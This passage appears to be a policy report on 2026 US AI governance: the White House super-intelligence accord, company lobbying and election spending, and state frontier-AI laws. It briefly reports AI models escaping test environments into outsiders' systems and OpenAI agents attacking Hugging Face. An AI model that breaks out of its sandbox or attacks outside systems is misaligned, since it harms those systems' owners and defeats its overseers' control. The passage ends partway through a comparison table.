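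Other developers then disclosed incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports four cases in which Anthropic's models got out of a test environment and into outsiders' systems without permission. Meta also reported that a model had reached beyond its test environment. These incidents were closer than Mythos to the focusing events in earlier industrial regulation, because the victims were outside organisations. But nobody died, and few members of the public would have noticed any effect.

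On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the name that Trump now prefers for AI. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to four layers of control:

- **Monitoring:** controls on what models can do and how they behave during training and use, including measures to stop them from hacking other systems.
- **Internal checks:** a team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
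- **Outside checks:** an independent auditor or evaluator.
- **Board oversight:** an independent committee of directors that receives reports from the teams and auditors.

The promise to stop models from hacking responds directly to the summer's incidents. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* explains that the accord creates no penalties, supervising agency or government certification, and does not specify what an auditor must test.

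By then, pressure for binding rules had grown, some of it from companies. OpenAI had called for mandatory national regulation earlier in the month, according to Reuters. Trump opposed it and said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord compromised by saying that in time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). Companies that wanted a law and companies that hoped to avoid one could both sign this without giving up their positions.

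Microsoft, Amazon, the chipmaker AMD and the software company Palantir did not sign the accord, though their leaders attended the White House meeting, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Chief executive Satya Nadella attended for Microsoft and founder Jeff Bezos for Amazon. Both companies had signed the 2023 commitments and were among the six highest scorers. In Malhotra and colleagues' experiments, a pledge reduced officials' support for a law much less when even a few companies stayed out. If legislators regard Microsoft and Amazon as frontier developers, the lack of their signatures could limit how much the accord reduces demand for a law.

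### What followed the accord

Five days later, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities. One of its leaders is Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which was already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. When the force began work in October, it told developers to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate a failure to take responsibility (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

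The force's vice chair, the Pentagon official Emil Michael, said in November that he hoped this approach would give Americans confidence that companies would "do the right thing". The alternative, he said, was "535 legislators writing a piece of regulation that could kill the industry", according to The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*. A Justice Department task force announced the next day has similar instructions, which include advising on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", as The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports.

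Michael's statement is unusually direct evidence of forestalling, but it doesn't quite fit the economic models, because a senior executive branch official was using companies' promises to discourage Congress from legislating. When the branches of government disagree about a law, the branch that opposes it can want a voluntary pledge as much as the industry does.

On 3 December the six companies met administration officials and agreed on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026):

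| Deadline | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for its controls, and aim to hold a first board committee meeting on compliance |

Dates make it easier to tell whether a company has acted, which was hard to do under the 2023 commitments. But the agreed steps, as CNA reports them, do not include publishing the auditors' findings, so an outsider may learn that a company has hired an auditor without learning whether its controls work.

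The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set common standards, which carries a legal risk. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. A statute would reduce the antitrust risk, because companies that obey the same legal standard don't have to agree on one among themselves. This gives even a cautious developer a practical reason to prefer a law.

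### Why two alarms produced pledges

The laws on boilers, food and drugs each followed a scandal or disaster and had an earlier law or bill to build on. When Mythos appeared, Congress had little to build on. The National Law Review judged in May that comprehensive federal AI legislation was unlikely in the near term, and a clearance system would have needed new legal authority and expert staff. By autumn, Congress had the FRONTIER Act to consider and several state laws to copy, so the lack of an earlier text is a weaker explanation for why the September accord was voluntary.

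Presidential opposition explains both results better. Presidents had pushed for the 1838 steamboat law and the 1906 food and drug law, whereas Trump resisted mandatory rules before and after each event of 2026. The events still led his administration, which had tried to remove restrictions on AI, to arrange model tests and audit deadlines by the end of the year. They seem to have raised the threat of regulation enough to produce pledges, but not enough to overcome opposition from a president who could veto a bill.

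This conclusion is tentative because both events happened in the same year under the same president. It may also be too early to judge the second one. Congress passed the 1938 drug act about eight months after the elixir deaths, and the accord's signatories met in December, only five months after the Hugging Face attack.

### Did pledges replace laws or supply their text?

Voluntary pledges seem to have replaced laws at the federal level in 2026, but to have served as a first draft for laws in the states. CSIS finds that the same measures appear repeatedly in state bills and voluntary frameworks: developers write a safety framework, assess and reduce risks, and publish the framework, often with parts removed. Anthropic offered a version of its approach as a model for legislators. State laws have since required large developers to publish a safety framework.

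According to Wildeford, safety regulation usually starts when one company tries a practice. Others adopt it, governments turn it into a shared promise, and a legislature eventually requires it. In aviation, his example, rules that airlines adopted through their own associations later became a basis for federal regulation. A voluntary trial also shows legislators that the practice is possible, much as early compliance does in Denicolò's model.

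But if industry writes the first draft of the rules, that draft can limit later laws. CSIS compares newer bills from California, Illinois, Michigan and New York and reports that none includes SB 1047's shutdown requirement. The laws that passed stayed close to industry practice, so the pledges may have made them easier to pass and less ambitious. The bills could also be modest because their sponsors wanted to avoid another veto after SB 1047 failed.

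Legislators also copied promises that companies had not visibly kept. The commitment to protect model weights had the lowest score in Wang and colleagues' study, yet nearly all the frameworks that CSIS compares include security measures of this kind. The poor evidence of compliance may have given legislators a reason to act.

A pledge can also influence the law without a new statute. In a negligence case, a court asks whether a company took reasonable care, and often looks at what others in the industry do. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) warns that commitments like the September accord can shape this standard even for companies that did not sign. If independent audits become normal among the six signatories, Microsoft might have to explain to a court why it did not have one.

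It is still uncertain whether the pledges prevented a federal law. Lyon argues that governments adopt voluntary programmes when political opposition has already ruled out stronger measures, which fits the Trump administration well. Without the accord, Trump might have done less. An effect is more likely in Congress, because some members want a statute and Michael hoped the pledges would make one seem unnecessary. The signatories' response when those members introduce a bill will be better evidence of their intentions than the accord is.

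## How AI companies divide over regulation

The six companies that signed the September accord want different things from legislators. Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked for mandatory national rules, while Meta set aside $65 million to help elect state politicians friendly to AI. Public statements and campaign donations are the best evidence of these differences, because companies don't have to state in their lobbying reports which side they took.

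### Open and closed models

In July 2026 Microsoft organised an open letter defending open-weight models, and 235 companies signed it. The signers included Nvidia, Amazon and the startup investor Y Combinator, and OpenAI signed later. They argued that outsiders can examine an open model and fix its weaknesses, while dependence on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, thinks they wanted to prevent federal limits on open models, which were a reasonable worry after the government's action against Anthropic's Fable.

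Anthropic did not sign the letter. Three days later it published its own position, in which chief executive Dario Amodei warned about cyberattacks, biological attacks and authoritarian governments with better models than America's. The company said it had never sought a ban on open models, but it wanted a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations". Distillation means training one model on the output of another, and the letter's signers had defended it as a widely used technique.

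Most of these positions match the companies' commercial interests. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and distillation lets a competitor copy abilities that Anthropic paid to develop. Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power, which customers can use to run open or closed models. OpenAI's position matches its interests less well, because it also earns its money mainly from closed models.

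### Size and existing safety practices

A small developer has little to fear from a law that applies only above a high revenue or compute threshold. It may still oppose the law if it builds its product on a larger company's open model, because the law could delay or restrict that model.

A company that already publishes a safety framework should find a disclosure law easy to obey, so it may tolerate one. But having a framework doesn't predict support for anything stricter. Most large developers, including Meta and xAI, had frameworks by early 2025, and they still disagree about regulation.

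Amodei wants much stricter rules. In June 2026 he proposed that governments be able to stop the release of a model that fails safety standards. Outside auditors would test models for loss of human control, dangerous automated research, and help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. Some competitors objected that tougher rules would slow American companies in their race with China, according to Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million*.

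### Investors, chip makers and business users

*Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has billions of dollars in AI startups. The firm also owns part of OpenAI. In Kennard's two-firm model, regulation reduces the firms' combined profit even when one of them gains, so an investor with shares in both would bear the combined loss. This may be why investors have financed the campaign against strict rules more consistently than developers have.

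Nvidia sells chips to developers of both open and closed models, so safety duties on developers would affect it only indirectly. Its dispute with the government is over exports. After months of lobbying by its chief executive, Jensen Huang, the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, according to Lau and colleagues. A company can therefore sign a safety accord while fighting other AI regulation, such as export controls.

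Business users have been less visible in the American dispute. In the 2020 European consultation, their views on legal requirements were close to those of technology companies.

### Founders and staff who disagree

Companies' interests don't fully explain their positions on regulation. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic because they worried that OpenAI was losing sight of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026). Mehlman and Perault argue in *How AI Is Changing Tech Policy Politics in Washington* (2024) that the main division is between people who trust government to write good rules for AI and people who expect those rules to protect established companies. On their account, two companies with similar products could disagree because their leaders have different views of government.

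Staff can also disagree with their managers. In February 2026 OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, told employees that the company would not donate to political action committees. Gold reports in *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs* that the company wanted to keep control of its political spending. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna had already given $25 million to Leading the Future, a political group that favours light regulation.

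OpenAI described Greg Brockman's first $25 million gift to the committee Leading the Future as personal. Employees criticised it as an attempt by the company's leaders to block AI regulation (Stan 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). In June OpenAI published a post saying that no outside group spoke for it. Ten days later Brockman told staff that Leading the Future had become a distraction and that he did not plan to give more, although the committee had announced a second $25 million from him. In July a group of employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for a rival committee, the Guardrails Alliance.

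Frontier developers compete for a small number of researchers, which gives those researchers unusual influence. The Guardrails Alliance credited pressure from inside and outside OpenAI for Brockman's decision.

### The rival election committees

Much of this money went to super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on federal elections. Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future in August 2025 to support candidates who want a single, light national framework for AI. Later that year, two former members of Congress responded by launching Public First Action, which campaigns for stronger safety rules (CNA's *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group*). Each network has a super PAC for Democrats, another for Republicans, and a nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors.

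The table's donor figures come from Stan and from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, and its results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known donors | Andreessen Horowitz, $50 million; the Brockmans, $25 million | Anthropic, $40 million of the $80 million that Public First Action raised |
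| Midterm spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on Alex Bores | $8 million against | $15 million for |

Anthropic gave $20 million in February and another $20 million in July. It said that no one could use the July money to help or oppose a candidate, so the $40 million total overstates its share of the election spending. Amodei gave $1 million of his own to the Public First super PAC. Employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave the super PAC more than $2 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

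Leading the Future won a larger share of its races, but many of its candidates held safe seats. Most of its candidates in competitive races lost, according to a WIRED report summarised in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. The group spent more than $4 million on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate who lost in strongly Republican South Carolina.

Its clearest success was against Bores, the architect of New York's AI safety law, who lost a Democratic primary for the House in June. Public First spent nearly twice as much on the race, so money alone cannot explain the result.

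The Democrats' success also makes the results hard to interpret. By July, about three-quarters of the Public First committees' direct election spending had gone to support Democrats, according to Citation Needed's tracker. Leading the Future had supported both parties, but all its spending against candidates had targeted Democrats. Democrats then won majorities in both chambers, which would have helped Public First's record whatever voters thought of AI.

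The advertisements often avoided the subject of AI. Leading the Future planned to talk about jobs and immigration, a method the cryptocurrency industry had used in 2024. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) describes an analysis by The Intercept, which found that the two networks spent most heavily in primaries and put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections. Candidates who won with this help had not necessarily persuaded voters about AI.

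Donors also did not always get the position they wanted. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, but he then endorsed state AI regulations that its donors opposed. Public First saw more direct gains when Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who had led work on major state AI laws, entered Congress with its support.

Meta concentrated on state elections, where campaigns cost less. The Decoder's *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians* attributes this focus to concern about rules that differ between states. The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (2026) reports that Meta's committees refunded $25 million to the company in July and August, and that Meta called the refunds "adjustments" and would not explain them.

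Opponents of regulation may also need fewer election wins than its supporters do, because they only have to stop a bill at one stage. After the midterms, Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out that AI regulation would need 60 votes in the Senate, where Democrats had won 56 seats.

### From the employee letter to calls for a law

On 28 July, employees of several AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing automated AI research. The letter started with 1,134 signatures (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and had 1,324 by 2 August. Amodei signed it, as did Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

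*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, from the newsletter thezvi, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that his company had helped word it and that he had discussed the "need" to slow development with White House officials. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the signers accepted that no company could realistically slow down alone. Anthropic faced this same free-riding problem when it withdrew its promise to pause.

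Endorsing the letter required little of a company because it did not commit anyone to a slowdown or to a particular law. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, says the letter requested tools to use if a slowdown ever became necessary. OpenAI had also signed the letter defending open models, which would be among the hardest models for any government to slow once the public had downloaded them.

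OpenAI went further on 9 September, when Lehane (2026) called for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation" in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* and said that the company would continue to support state safety bills until Congress acted. In June, the Los Angeles Times had described OpenAI as wanting only federal regulation. The two positions are compatible if state laws are OpenAI's second choice, but they would lead to different lobbying while Congress is deadlocked.

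Three days later Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first of these on its own. Altman promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026).

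Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the industry did not need a general slowdown, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model because of safety concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). Sacks had used the same reasoning in May to argue against government approval of new models. Musk's three words and Altman's promise also did not bind their companies to anything, but Altman's promise named an action that outsiders could check.

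### Support for a rule, a bill or a national standard

These statements can sound more alike than they are, because nearly everyone in the dispute says they want national rules.

| Group | National rules | State laws |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mandatory tests and government power to block a release | Supports laws such as California's and New York's |
| OpenAI | Mandatory rules based on what models can do | Supports safety bills until Congress acts |
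| Leading the Future | A single framework with light regulation | Its nonprofit arm wants federal law to override them |
| CCIA | A single national standard | Opposed Connecticut's broad AI law |

CCIA, a tech trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue CCIA's economist expects from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate relies on CCIA's own assumptions. Even if the figure were right, it would support removing state laws with or without a federal safety duty.

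Leading the Future's nonprofit arm has urged Congress to adopt the White House framework of March 2026, which would override state AI laws, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog's Online Tracker*. Such a group may care more about having a single national standard than about what that standard requires. Anthropic seems to care less about uniformity, since it supports both state laws and a strict federal one.

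A company can also support rules in general but fight a particular bill, as American chemical companies did in 2010. A developer that supports "capability-based" regulation could still oppose any particular penalty, auditor or list of capabilities, so its proposed amendments would be better evidence of its position than its endorsement.

### Would safety law entrench the largest developers?

Many critics think large developers favour safety law because it would protect them from competitors. A 2025 article in the journal *AI & Society* argues that safety regulation is prone to capture. Groups that usually disagree share this concern. Andreessen Horowitz told the UK Parliament that governments must not let large AI companies form a "government-protected cartel" because of speculative risks. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against corporate concentration, warned that large companies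 could use their wealth to influence regulation and distract officials with improbable dangers.

The argument that regulation can help large companies keep out competitors is strongest for licensing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, both suggested a federal AI agency in 2023. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, liked the general idea of an AI regulator but doubted that it should grant "golden ticket" licences to large developers, because he thought big companies could use their political influence on the agency to keep competitors out.

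A 2025 paper by Yew and Judge makes a different criticism, that companies can use safety to resist oversight. A company might offer its own tests or precautions as a reason for officials not to regulate it, as Zuckerberg seemed to do in September. The two criticisms predict opposite behaviour. If large developers want protection from competitors, they should lobby for a binding rule, but if they use safety work to avoid oversight, they should prefer voluntary pledges.

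Supporters of recent safety laws reply that the costs fall on the largest companies. California's SB 53 reserves its main duties for developers with high revenue, and the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House, covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Kennard's model implies that exempting smaller competitors weakens a large firm's commercial reason to support a rule.

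This reply works well against the claim that disclosure laws crush small companies, but less well when a company expects to grow past a threshold or when a licensing agency has discretion over who may release a model. A threshold also can't prevent regulatory capture after a law passes. Some proposals outside the main safety bills could protect leading developers more directly. For instance, a crackdown on distillation would make it harder for a rival to catch up cheaply, even if it also reduced a real security risk.

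### How to tell sincere support from strategic support

Anthropic made its first $20 million donation in February 2026, before Mythos and the Hugging Face attack, when the White House opposed most AI regulation. OpenAI called for mandatory rules after its own agents had carried out that attack and a law had become more likely. This timing makes OpenAI's support look more strategic than Anthropic's, in Vormedal and Meckling's terms. But a company's leaders might also change their minds because an accident has shown them that the danger is real.

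A company's willingness to accept burdensome rules would be better evidence that it supports regulation. Amodei wants a power to block releases, which would apply first to the most capable models, including Anthropic's. But Anthropic could still gain if it expects to pass the tests more easily than its rivals. Its support would be more convincing if it continued after amendments removed that advantage.

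The sponsor of the FRONTIER Act announced in November that she would rewrite it so that it did not preempt stronger state laws. The change would test companies' motives, because a company that wants the bill's safety duties should still support it, while one that mainly wanted to escape state laws would have much less reason to. Broadband Breakfast asks whether CCIA would accept a federal minimum that leaves stronger state laws in place.

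It would also help to know what companies do in private, such as which amendments their lobbyists request and whether they pay a trade association that fights a bill they publicly support. If a frontier developer resigned from an association over a safety bill, as PG&E left the Chamber of Commerce over carbon limits, it would lose useful allies, so the resignation would be harder to dismiss as public relations than an open letter.

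## State laws on frontier AI in the United States

Between September 2025 and July 2026, California, New York and Illinois each enacted a law on frontier developers. Other states failed to pass one, or passed an AI law and then cut it back. These bills concern the same technology and drew many of the same lobbyists, so they are easier to compare with one another than with a law on steamboats or chemicals. They also forced companies to take positions on particular clauses, which commits them to more than a general endorsement of regulation does.

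### California's two attempts

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, and SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later. Democrats controlled the legislature both times, so a change of author, governor or party can't explain the different result. The text, however, had changed a great deal. The table draws mainly on CSIS and on Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

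| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Who had duties | Developers, operators of computing clusters, auditors | Developers |
| Models | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing cost, plus some fine-tuned versions | Over 10^26 operations; main duties only if the developer has $500 million in revenue |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down a model and its derivatives | No such duty |
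| Liability | Developers liable for some harmful uses of their models | Fines of up to $1 million for breaking the act's own rules |
| Outside audit | Required | Optional, but the developer must disclose whether it used one |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

Experts told CSIS that even strong European supporters of AI safety would have found SB 1047 too burdensome at the time. SB 53 mostly requires developers to describe what they do. It also protects employees who report dangers and starts work on a public computing cluster for research (Fortune, 2025).

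Newsom's stated reason for vetoing SB 1047 doesn't explain why he signed SB 53. He objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. But SB 53 has the same compute threshold and applies its main duties only to companies with high revenue. Legislators dropped a provision in an earlier draft that would have had the Attorney General propose ways to deal with dangerous smaller developers. Either Newsom cared less about coverage than his message implied, or he thought narrow coverage was acceptable in a law that required less of developers.

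The companies' positions also changed. Tech companies strongly opposed SB 1047, arguing that it would hold back California's AI industry. Wiener took the narrower bill directly to the large developers. Anthropic backed it near the end of the session, and OpenAI and Meta did not publicly oppose it, according to *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* (2025).

In the month he vetoed the first bill, Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment to advise the state on AI. Their group released a draft report in March 2025, took comments and published the final version in June. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no position on any bill. It recommended that developers publish more about their safety practices, that employees and outside evaluators have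 legal protection, and that the state collect reports of incidents. Wiener built SB 53 around these ideas, and a veto would have been awkward for Newsom because he had asked for the advice. Wiener also worked with the governor's office on the text.

The report had less influence on audits. It called independent risk assessment "essential", according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The month after it came out, legislators added an annual audit requirement to SB 53 but removed it before the bill reached Newsom. CSIS attributes the weakness of such clauses to industry opposition. Expert backing seems to have helped with measures that companies could tolerate but made little difference to one they resisted.

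These two bills are the closest pair of cases available, but the text, the companies' positions and the process all changed between them. The second bill's lighter text may have satisfied Newsom on its own, or it may have led companies to drop their opposition, which then influenced him.

### New York's bill and the governor's rewrite

New York's legislature approved the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, a stricter bill than SB 53. It passed the state Senate almost unanimously in June 2025, according to IAPP. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025) reports that two industry groups, NetChoice and the American Innovators Network, had lobbied unsuccessfully against it. The bill barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion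 in damage. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

The lobbyists then turned to Governor Kathy Hochul. New York governors can delay a decision on a bill for months or sign it on the understanding that legislators will amend it the next year. San Francisco Public Press describes how technology lobbyists exploited this procedure, which let them focus on persuading one official instead of two legislative chambers.

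Alphabet and Meta concentrated their New York lobbying money on bills like RAISE, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025). *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged* reports that the AI Alliance, whose members include universities, paid for advertisements against the bill. The American Prospect reports that a group aligned with the investor Andreessen Horowitz sent text messages to New Yorkers, and that supporters of the bill had also held a fundraiser for Hochul. The Tech Oversight Project (2025) helped organise a letter supporting the bill, which more than 150 parents signed.

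In December Hochul proposed to replace almost the whole bill with the wording of SB 53. AI companies and startups had been asking for something close to that, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). The sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, refused at first, then negotiated. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that they won back a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which starts when a company reasonably believes one has occurred. They also got a new state office with wider authority than any in California. The final text lets that office write rules and consider further reporting requirements, so it could later make the law stricter without a new vote.

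New York's RAISE Act lost its ban on releasing unsafe models, its protections for whistleblowers, and a threshold based on computing cost that would have covered well-funded companies with little revenue and some Chinese developers. Its maximum fines fell to $1 million and $3 million. Governor Hochul signed the original act on 19 December 2025 and the amended one on 27 March 2026.

Accounts differ on when the audit requirement was removed. Cooley and National Law Review write that the act still required annual audits when Hochul signed it in December. But before the signing, Bores said he had already taken audits out because the industry refused to accept them, according to TechCrunch's *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores*. MultiState also lists audits only in the version of the bill that its sponsors introduced. If Bores is right, the companies got the sponsors to drop audits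 and did not need the governor to do it.

Federal pressure probably had little to do with Hochul's rewrite of the New York bill. She signed it eight days after President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws (Levi, Cruz Melendez et al., 2026, *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law*). The order created a task force to sue states and threatened some of their federal funding. However, Axios reported on the day of the order that the rewrite was already under way. Hochul may still have expected federal action, but companies had been asking for the change before the order appeared.

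After California passed SB 53, companies could present its terms as the reasonable limit for other states. CSIS suggests that the law had a "lock-in effect", because the New York and Massachusetts bills quickly moved closer to its terms. A modest first law can therefore make a stricter second one harder to pass. New York still went further in a few respects, which Bores took as proof that SB 53 was not the upper limit.

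### Illinois keeps the audit

In April 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic supported different bills in Illinois. OpenAI backed SB 3444, which experts told Fortune (2026) was markedly weak on companies' liability for catastrophes. Anthropic backed SB 3261, which would have required safety and child protection plans and made developers liable for certain harms to children. Both companies then supported SB 315, a third bill based on the California and New York laws. The Senate passed it 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to the Daily Herald's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026.

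SB 315 is the first American law to make large frontier developers hire an outside auditor every year. Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), the version that the Senate sponsor filed on 19 May, sets out how this would work:

- The auditor and the developer can have no financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result.
- The auditor sees unredacted documents, though the developer can restrict copying and note-taking.
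- The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, and on its internal controls.
- The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

The audit mainly checks whether a company does what its own safety framework promises. A developer could promise four steps, take all four, pass its audit and still release something dangerous, as Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, pointed out in WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026).

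Trade associations still opposed the clause. TechNet, a network of technology executives, said the state would be forcing private auditors to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. NetChoice, CCIA and the Chamber of Progress also opposed the bill, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). The paper finds their argument weak because audits don't start until 2028.

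Sponsors of the Illinois act made several concessions. They delayed its main duties by a year and specified that private citizens could not sue under it. They also clarified what qualifications auditors need and how trade secrets are protected, in response to Senate Republicans, Anthropic, Secure AI and the state emergency agency. The act stops cities and counties from regulating AI, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains, so developers gained somewhat more uniform rules within the state.

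OpenAI's testimony suggests that it wanted uniformity across states too, and that it may accept similar state laws if it cannot get a federal one. Its representative, Caitlin Niedermeyer, told senators in April that the federal government was best placed to lead, but that Illinois, California and New York could create a "de facto national direction of travel" if they aligned their laws. Legislators estimated that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market.

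Pritzker signed the Illinois law several days before the OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, so neither that attack nor the disclosures that followed can have led to the law. Anthropic's Mythos model, announced in April, is a more plausible influence. The House sponsor, Daniel Didech, cited it when he argued for the bill, along with a mass shooting that he said AI had inspired and an attack on a water utility. But Bommasani and colleagues had already written in June 2025 that Illinois legislators were considering annual third-party audits, so Mythos did not put the audit clause on the agenda, though it may have helped the clause survive.

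### California builds a system for auditors

California still had no audit requirement when the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) reviewed the question in July. Its analysis lists four bills that lost an audit requirement: SB 53, two on companion chatbots and one on AI in health care. The committee thought the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who could audit and by what standard. It based this partly on a letter in which trade groups, including TechNet and CCIA, called AI auditing "virtually non-existent" as a profession.

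Two bills addressed that complaint. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, sets up a voluntary system for approving organisations that assess AI models. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, as CIO Dive reports. Newsom signed both in September 2026.

TechNet had opposed audits in Illinois because there were no standards for them. It then opposed California's SB 813, which would create such standards, arguing that they could conflict with those of other states and that legislators were already negotiating separate audit rules. The California Chamber of Commerce doubted that a seven-member commission could know enough about every field that uses AI. Both objections have some force, and the final law gave the work to a state agency, with working groups to advise it. But TechNet's opposition in both states makes it hard to believe that better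 standards would win its support.

California's law doesn't require any developer to hire an auditor. *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that the state must start certifying auditing organisations by January 2028, and shows why it is difficult for them to be independent. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free. An investigator that couldn't afford to pay for that access would have depended on the company it was investigating to provide it.

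Unlike the Illinois law, SB 813 reached the governor after the July incidents. In his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Sen. Jerry McNerney linked the bill to that week's news about the dangers of AI agents. But the state Senate had passed an earlier version 31 to 7 before the attack. The incidents might have made the bill easier to sign, but they did not turn it into a mandatory scheme.

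### Bills that failed or shrank

Utah's HB 286 resembled SB 53 in most respects. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, put its heaviest duties on developers with at least $500 million in revenue, and gave them 15 days to report an incident. It went further by requiring child protection plans for popular chatbots. On 12 February 2026 the White House sent its letter against the bill to the Republican majority leader of the Utah Senate, and the bill died in that chamber after clearing a House committee.

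Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill's sponsor, Doug Fiefia, won a Republican primary in June against a sitting state senator, with 69.5% of the vote, so he will join the chamber where his bill died. The primary was about much more than AI, but the result suggests that the White House's objection carried more weight with Republican legislators than with Republican voters.

Colorado's AI Act gave the developers and business users of AI systems a duty of care to prevent discrimination in important decisions, such as hiring. It did not single out frontier models. Legislators replaced it in May 2026, before any judge had ruled on xAI's suit, so the case shows that the cost and uncertainty of a lawsuit can be enough to make a state retreat, but not whether Colorado would have lost.

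Michigan's HB 4668 would require audits, and CSIS judged in June that the bill was not close to final approval. Massachusetts's S 2630 closely follows SB 53 and would make audits optional, but it had not passed either.

### The cases compared

Dashes mark positions that CSIS and Broadband Breakfast don't give.

| Bill and result | Party control | Developers | Outside groups | Federal pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
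| California SB 1047: vetoed, 2024 | Democratic | Tech companies fought it | AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported it | Came before Trump's second term |
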